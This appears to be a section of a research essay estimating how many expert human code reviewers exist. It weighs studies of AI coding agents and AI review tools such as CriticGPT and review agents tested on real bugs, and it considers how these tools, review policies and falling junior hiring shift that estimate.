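
People reviewed about 65% of the agent-written changes if the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer. If that developer counts as the author, a second person took part in about 25%, compared with 48% of human-written changes. The remaining 75% is fairly close to the 70% that Duma and colleagues found in projects with both kinds of change, although the two measures differ.

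The share of agent-written changes with no review is 34.5% in this table but was 12% for February because the two figures are weighted differently and cover different periods. The 34.5% is an average that counts every project equally and includes the early months, when review was rarer, while the 12% counts every pull request equally and covers only the last month. Weighting alone can produce a large gap. If one large project merges 900 changes and leaves 90 unreviewed, while nine small projects merge ten each and review none, 18% of all the changes are unreviewed but the average across projects is 91%.

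For expert code, the best of these measures is the share that a second person reviewed. A developer who started an agent has usually read its explanation and wants the change to work, which makes it hard for them to judge the code independently. Even a second person may become less careful with practice. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which reviewers of agent-written code approved more and commented less over time.

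Both studies also end too early to show whether human review kept pace with the sharp rise in agent pull requests after March.

### Experienced developers after Copilot arrived

AI tools that came before agents may also have shifted work towards reviewers. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, studied the preview release of GitHub Copilot in June 2021, when it could only suggest code to a human programmer. The preview supported five languages, including Python and JavaScript. Among 1,699 contributors to Microsoft-owned open-source projects, the study compared those who used these languages with those who used others, such as C++ and Java, over the year before and the year after the release.

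After Copilot arrived, the core developers (the quarter who had previously made the most commits) reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits. Commits by the least active contributors rose by 43.5%. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more follow-up commits after submission. Xu and colleagues conclude that AI tools helped less experienced people write more code and left experienced people with more code to check.

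The extra reviews probably can't explain the whole fall in commits. A core developer who used to make 100 commits and do 100 reviews would now make 81 commits and do 106 or 107 reviews. Each extra review would have to take as long as about three commits to explain the fall. Each review may also take longer than before, or some core developers may have moved to other work.

Part of the fall may also come from how the study chose the core developers. People picked for making unusually many commits in one year tend to make fewer in the next, with or without Copilot. A comparison can remove this effect by allowing for the same decline among core developers who used the other languages, but Xu and colleagues' equation for individuals has no separate term for that decline. This objection applies less to the rise in reviews, because the study didn't pick people for how much they reviewed.

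Xu and colleagues also couldn't observe who used Copilot, so they inferred access from the programming language and the project. Their results are therefore modest evidence that AI tools can take experienced developers away from writing code, but they can't show how large the effect is now that agents submit whole changes.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is an extreme case of code being produced faster than people can read it. A port rewrites existing software for another language or system. One engineer oversaw this port of 535,496 lines in 11 days.

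At an assumed 300 lines an hour, one person would take about 1,785 hours, or 45 working weeks, to read the code once. This rate matches the half hour per change assumed for the reviewing test, because the changes in Braz's experiments were about 150 lines long. Finishing within the 11 days would take 20 people reading for eight hours a day. Even at 1,000 lines an hour, or less than four seconds a line, one person would need 13 weeks.

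Output per developer is also rising in ordinary development, but more slowly. At He's company, the average developer changed about 12,500 lines in April 2026, up from 5,200 a month in early 2025. At 300 lines an hour, a colleague would need 42 hours a month to read those changes, up from 17. If every developer read as much code as they wrote, reading would take about a quarter of their working time.

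People who accept a port as large as Bun's have to check it mostly by running it. They can compare its behavior with the old version's, and tests written for the old version can often run on the new one. This comparison can still miss timing faults, and it helps little with a new feature, which has no earlier version.

Another option is to read a random sample, which can show that a port is bad, but a reasonable amount of reading can't show that it is safe. Suppose a reviewer divides the port into 1,000 parts of about 535 lines and reads 60 of them, which takes 107 hours. If she finds no serious fault and never misses one, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the parts are faulty, which still allows for almost 50. If she detects only 70% of faulty parts, the limit rises to about 70 parts.

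### Rationing the reviewers' time

When reviewers can't read everything, a project has to limit what reaches them. @IT's *AIは企業が使うOSSを救うのか、壊すのか* (2026) reports that GitHub compares the flood of poor AI-generated contributions to a denial-of-service attack on human attention. Such an attack normally involves sending a server so many requests that it can't answer the genuine ones. Some maintainers now use AI tools to sort incoming reports and spot duplicates.

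Contributions from strangers are the easiest to limit, and they were already growing before the summer. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026) reports that pushes and pull requests from developers in one country to public projects in another rose by 16% in one quarter. Projects can slow these contributions without having to judge anyone by limiting how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. curl went further by taking a five-week break from security reports.

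Vouching is more selective, because a newcomer can submit changes only after someone the project trusts has vouched for them. The project judges each person once instead of judging every change from a stranger. This saves time only if the person comes back, since vouching for someone who sends a single patch may take longer than reading the patch. Corbet followed newcomers to the Linux kernel and found that 36% never contributed to another release. The rule also makes it harder for unknown programmers to gain the experience they need to become reviewers.

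Maintainers can also close a project to outside pull requests and accept only descriptions of problems. This makes more sense when code is easy to produce. An outsider's patch used to save the maintainers the work of writing it, but if an agent can write a similar patch in minutes, most of the remaining work is review, which the outsider can't take over. Closing the project does mean losing the occasional patch from someone who understands a problem better than the maintainers do.

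None of these rules helps a company whose own staff produce the extra changes. Such a company could require a senior engineer to approve every change, but there are too few senior engineers to do this. At the April 2026 rate, the 344 engineers in He's breakdown by level would open about 15,200 pull requests a month. If each pull request needed approval from one of the 71 staff and principal engineers, each of them would have to approve about 215 a month, or ten per working day. If only 5% of changes needed senior approval, each would have to approve about 11 a month.

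Smaller pull requests can make review easier, though they don't reduce the number of lines. In July, GitHub introduced a tool that divides a large change into a series of small ones, and more than 264,000 people had used it by September, according to @IT.

The company or project still has to decide which changes need an expert. People already seem to judge this informally. Among projects that merge some changes without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agent-written changes to tests had no human review, compared with 41% of refactorings (changes meant to reorganise code without altering what it does) and 25% of bug fixes. But the type of change is an imperfect guide to risk. A refactoring of kernel code can introduce a timing fault, and Trae's change to Django looked like a small adjustment to a text format.

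Sorting errors can use up much of the experts' time. Suppose that 0.3% of the 108 million changes merged in an average month need an expert, and that a sorting rule catches 80% of these but also flags 1% of the routine ones. Experts would then receive about 260,000 changes a month that need them and 1.08 million that don't. At 80 reviews a month each, 17,000 experts would be just enough to review them all, but four fifths of their reviews would be of routine code. The rule would also miss 65,000 changes a month that need an expert.

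## Adjusting the range for AI review tools and new entrants

The range of 3,000 to 100,000 expert reviewers counts people who could pass the test unaided, but many reviewers now use AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at one large company in July and August, in which 82% had used AI for review. If a tool lets an ordinary developer find faults that only an expert would otherwise find, the range is much too low.

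AI tools could raise a reviewer's detection rate, which would let more people pass. They could also cut the time needed to review each change, so the same experts could cover more code. But reviewers may trust a tool too much and stop looking for the faults it misses, which would make some experts worse at reviewing.

In the invented pool of 1,000 candidates, 100 find 80% of faults, 300 find 50% and 600 find 20%. If they all get a tool that finds 60%, and their misses are unrelated to the tool's, the middle group misses 50% × 40%, or 20%, and so finds 80%. The strong group finds 92% and the weak group 68%. With a standard of 70%, the number of candidates who meet it rises from 100 to 400.

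Real gains would be smaller, because people and tools tend to miss the same faults. Someone who reads only the lines the tool has flagged can't find more than 60% of the faults. The tool's false alarms also add to the reviewer's own. If the tool objects to 30% of correct changes and the reviewer dismisses two thirds of those objections, she still raises false alarms on 10% of correct changes, the most the proposed test allows, even if she makes no other mistakes.

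A second reader also helps less when both use the same tool. Two average candidates with this tool would together miss 10% of faults (40% × 50% × 50%), while two unaided people who each find 80% would miss 4% (20% × 20%).

### CriticGPT in 2024

In an early test of AI help with code review, OpenAI researchers trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out faults in code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). To get code with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also ran an AI critic on the altered code three times and aimed for bugs that it missed at least once.

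Contractors then rated several critiques of each answer, and a second model learned to predict their ratings. The researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model would score highly. For the final version, they generated 28 candidate critiques per answer and kept the one with the highest value of

score = predicted rating + λ × number of passages criticised

A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones.

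Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code by hand, usually for about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these contractors. On code with natural errors, raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a person's in 63% of cases.

In OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, contractors in the combined condition started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone, and a second contractor preferred their critiques to the unaided ones more than 60% of the time. These human-AI teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone but invented fewer, so the person contributed mainly by removing false alarms. The teams still invented more bugs than unaided people did.

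CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated flawless. In 24% of the cases where it flagged a problem, a contractor who saw the critique agreed that the answer had a substantial problem. Without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. This comparison overstates how much CriticGPT helped, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged.

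The code in these experiments was short and never spanned multiple files. The contractors were typical of those OpenAI employed, and McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely beat the models. The results are good evidence that an AI system could outperform ordinary paid reviewers in 2024, but not that it could replace someone who knows an operating system kernel.

### Starting from the tool's review

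*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI review tool draws attention away from the problems it misses. The researchers planted problems in small Java and Python programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a review by GPT-4, and the rest from a review listing every planted problem. The researchers had written this last kind themselves but presented it as AI-generated.

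| Starting point | Planted problems found | Different lines commented on | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% (median) | 484 | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | 50% (median) | 371 | 56 minutes |
| Complete review | Usually 100% | 407 | 57 minutes |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If developers had searched for the other 58% as well as they did when working alone, they would have found about half of them and finished with roughly 71% of the total. They finished with 50%, so they apparently missed many problems they would have found alone. The problems GPT-4 missed were probably harder than average, which may explain part of the shortfall.

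Developers kept 7.1 of GPT-4's 8.8 comments on average, although two independent developers judged the extra problems it raised less serious than the planted ones. There was no sign that it saved time, though the differences in time were not statistically significant, and even a complete and correct review takes time to read and check.

Most of the planted problems made the code harder to maintain rather than incorrect, and current models find far more problems than GPT-4 did. But the narrowing of attention is a human tendency, so it may persist with better tools. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the tool's review only after the person has finished their own.

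Developers may not like that order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at WirelessCar Sweden in which developers tried one tool that gave its review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred to have the AI's review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. They could prefer this order even if it made them miss more problems.

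### Review agents on real bugs

The best recent measurement of AI review comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. They traced 1,000 real bugs from 98 open-source projects to the changes that introduced them. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before merging, and the rest got past review and were fixed later.

An AI agent received each change with its title and description, without being told that there was a bug. The agent listed its findings in order of severity, and three AI judges decided by majority vote whether the known bug was among the first five.

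| Model | Bugs people caught in review | Bugs people missed in review | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |

The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 took five months. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

Yang and colleagues report that people alone catch 50% of bugs and that people and the best agent together catch 82.1%. The 50% follows from the benchmark's design, because they chose equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed. They calculated the 82.1% by adding the 500 of 1,000 bugs that people caught to the 321 (64.2%) that Opus 5 caught among the other 500. No person worked with an agent in this comparison. A real team would reach 82.1% only if the person still found everything she would have found alone and also recognised every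 correct finding by the agent. The developers in the 2024 experiment did not keep up their own search in this way.

The agent and the human reviewers also tended to miss the same bugs. The odds that Opus 5 would find a bug were about 2.2 times as high if a person had caught it in review as if no one had. Adding an agent therefore helps less than it would if the agent and the reviewers missed bugs independently.

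Opus 5's detection rate of 71.9% is just above the 70% proposed for expert reviewers, but it was measured on easier code. The benchmark covers Python, Rust, C#, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, but not C and C++, in which most kernels and database engines are written. It also can't measure a false-alarm rate, because every change contains a known bug. Opus 5 reported about six findings per change, and nobody determined how many of the findings other than the known bug were correct.

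Yang and colleagues also tested agents on 800 changes from two private repositories at a large company, where performance fell by up to 25.5%. The bug was visible in the changed lines in 22.8% of the private tasks and 46.1% of the public ones. The agents' odds of success were 2.6 times as high for visible bugs. Kernel faults often depend on code outside the change, so agents would probably do worse on kernel changes than on the public tasks.

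Some agents also treated misleading descriptions or code comments as accurate. An expert reviewer must be able to judge a change without relying on its author's account, so the overall score understates how much this weakness matters.

### Whether reviewers save time

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 68% of respondents said AI had made their reviewing faster and 11% said slower. But people who used AI for review had slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume of changes, probably because overloaded reviewers have more reason to try a tool. About 9% of the people invited gave usable answers, and nobody timed their work, so the survey is weak evidence of how much time the tools save.

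Reading poor suggestions takes up some of the time that a review tool saves. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from human reviewers. If each suggestion takes two minutes to consider, a developer spends about 12 minutes per adopted AI suggestion and under four per adopted human suggestion.

The tools look better on other measures. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) describes one company's deployment, in which developers marked 73.8% of automated comments as resolved. But a developer can resolve a comment without adopting the suggested code, so this figure is not comparable with the 16.6%.

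Predicting which changes need the most attention might save more time. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, trained a model on features such as the size of a change and the types of file it touches. The 20% of pull requests that the model ranked highest included 69% of those that later attracted the most reviews and comments. This could help a maintainer plan her day, but a small change to encryption code may attract little discussion and still need an expert to review it.

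### Why a merge rate is weak evidence

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,109 pull requests from a collection of agent-written changes and compared merge rates among the 2,456 on which reviewers commented without giving a formal verdict. Developers merged 127 of the 281 that only AI tools reviewed (45.2%) and 804 of the 1,176 that only people reviewed (68.4%). When both took part, the rate was between 61% and 68%.

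A high merge rate can result from poor review. If 20 of 100 changes contain a serious fault, a reviewer who finds every fault lets 80 through and one who finds none lets all 100 through, so the worse reviewer has the higher merge rate.

The two groups of changes may also have differed before anyone reviewed them. In this data, AI tools commented but never approved or rejected a change, so a person still had to decide to merge it. A change that no person commented on may be one that nobody wanted. About 20% of the changes with AI review alone were still open, compared with 10% of those with human review alone. Excluding open changes, the merge rates were 56% for AI review alone and 76% for human review alone.

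Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that poor comments contributed to the low merge rate. On 59 of the 98 changes that developers closed without merging after AI-only review, no more than 30% of the comments raised what the researchers counted as an important problem. But the researchers didn't score the comments on the 127 merged changes, and those comments might have been just as poor.

Developers can also merge code without really reviewing it. Dao and colleagues examined 33,707 agent-written pull requests and found that developers merged 28.3% of them within about a minute. The share was 42.9% for OpenAI's Codex and 0.1% for GitHub Copilot. Such a large difference probably reflects how people use the two agents more than how good the code is.

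### From reading code to judging a specification

A tool can save an expert more time if it reports a fault with a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, because the expert can then easily confirm the fault. Agents don't yet do this routinely. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps and spent most of the rest reading and searching.

A machine-checked proof can cover every input. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a person or an AI system writes a proof that the program satisfies it. A small program called a proof checker verifies every step, so the reviewer doesn't have to read the proof or trust its author. She still has to judge whether the specification describes the right behavior and whether the proof's assumptions hold.

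For example, suppose a filesystem needs a function that finds a free block of disk space, and each block has a mark that says "free" or "in use". The specification says:

*The function returns a block that was marked free when the function started.*

The program looks at the blocks in order and returns the first one marked free. It returns a block only after finding it marked free, and it changes no marks, so the block must have been marked free at the start. The proof checker accepts this proof.

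Suppose that blocks 1 and 2 are in use and blocks 3 and 4 are free. The first call returns block 3, and the computer stores a letter there. Block 3 is still marked free, so the next call returns it again, and a photograph overwrites the letter. Both calls met the specification, which never required the program to reserve the block.

A better specification has three conditions:

- the returned block was marked free before the call;
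- the same block is marked in use after the call;
- every other mark is unchanged.

Without the last condition, the function could free a block that held someone else's file. Even this version isn't safe on a computer with several processors. Two of them could both read block 3 as free before either marks it, so the specification must also require the check and the marking to happen as one indivisible step. It should also define what happens when the disk is full.

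The reviewer here reads a few lines of specification instead of the whole program, but she needs to know how filesystems can fail in order to notice what those lines leave out. Proofs could therefore let each expert review more code without making many more people experts. An AI system could also write the specification, but an expert reviewer would still have to judge it independently, as part of the author's account.

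Reviewers report a similar shift even without proofs. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% agreed that their reviewing had moved towards broader concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Also, 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. Some of that effort is working out what the author wanted, because authors can't always explain code an AI system wrote for them.

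Rahman and colleagues found that 55.2% of reviewers would accept their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence for an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. Reviewers were also less willing to rely on test coverage for AI-written changes. These are the standards reviewers stated, and they may not keep to them under pressure.

### How people become expert reviewers

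Most expert reviewers learn by working on difficult code for years while more experienced people correct them. Nobody has measured how long this takes. Ten years seems a reasonable guess for a kernel or a database engine, though someone with a good teacher and a narrow specialism may need less.

AI tools may weaken the training that code review provides. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% agreed that review felt less like a chance to mentor the code's author than before, and 19% disagreed. One reviewer said that authors now passed his comments straight to an AI system. Half of respondents also said that review had become less useful for learning new ways to write code. Rahman and colleagues list the effect on junior reviewers' skills among the open questions for research.

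In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin report a randomised trial at Anthropic on how AI help affects learning. They asked 52 mostly junior developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library for running several operations at once, and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on debugging questions. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but this difference could be due to chance.

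Debugging is similar to what an expert reviewer does, so the result is a reason for concern. But the trial covered one short session, and developers who rely on AI at first may catch up later. Those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score better than those who had it write the code, but they chose their own approach, so they may already have been better learners.

Fewer young people may also be getting the first job where this training starts. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of American payroll records by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was almost 20% lower in July 2025 than at its peak in late 2022.

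Economists disagree about how much of the fall AI caused. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, so they might have cut junior hiring anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared jobs within the same companies and still found that employment of young workers had fallen in the most AI-exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. That comparison removes the effect of any shock that hits all of a company's jobs equally, but not of one that mainly hits junior programmers.

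How long the fall in junior hiring lasts matters more for the future supply of experts than what caused it. Suppose there are 17,000 expert reviewers, and each works for 25 years after qualifying. If their number is steady, about 680 leave each year and 680 replace them. If the number of new experts then falls by 20%, there are 136 fewer each year, or 1,360 fewer after a decade, a loss of 8%. If training takes ten years, that loss would begin ten years after junior hiring fell.

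The profession is getting older. According to SlashData, the share of developers aged 18 to 24 fell from about 31% in early 2022 to 23% in early 2025, while the share aged 35 to 44 rose from 22% to 26%. Because the total grew from 31 million to 47.2 million, the number aged 18 to 24 still rose by about a million, and the number aged 35 to 44 rose from about 7 million to 12 million.

This growth adds people old enough to have had the necessary training, but probably far fewer expert reviewers, because years of general programming were a poor predictor of fault detection in experiments by Braz and colleagues. Some of the growth may also reflect SlashData's broad definition of a developer.

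### The range after each adjustment

The table applies one effect at a time to the combined range. The effect sizes are assumptions, chosen to show how much each effect could matter. The row for time saved gives the number of unaided experts who could do the same amount of reviewing.

| Effect | Assumed size | Low | Middle | High | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3,000 | 17,000 | 100,000 | |
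| Higher detection rate | Twice as many people pass | 6,000 | 34,000 | 200,000 | AI alone on ordinary code |
| Less time per change | 40 minutes instead of 60 | 4,500 | 25,500 | 150,000 | No saving in 2024; self-reported savings in 2026 |
| Misplaced trust | One expert in five falls below the standard | 2,400 | 13,600 | 80,000 | Narrower attention in a small experiment |
| Fewer entrants | 20% fewer new experts for ten years | 2,800 | 15,600 | 92,000 | Junior employment, but not the supply of experts |
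| Older workforce | 10% more experts | 3,300 | 18,700 | 110,000 | Developers' ages, but not their reviewing ability |

Together, all five effects would multiply the middle value by about 2.4, to the equivalent of roughly 41,000 unaided experts, which is still well inside the original range. A higher detection rate is the effect most likely to push the estimate above that range, because the middle value would reach about 100,000 if AI help let six times as many people pass.

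Nobody has yet tested whether it does. A company could give its kernel or compiler engineers the proposed test of 40 faulty and 40 correct changes, with an AI tool available for a randomly chosen half of the changes. The company could then measure how the tool affected detection, false alarms and review time. If it included some engineers from ordinary web teams, it could also count how many of those engineers passed only with the tool's help.
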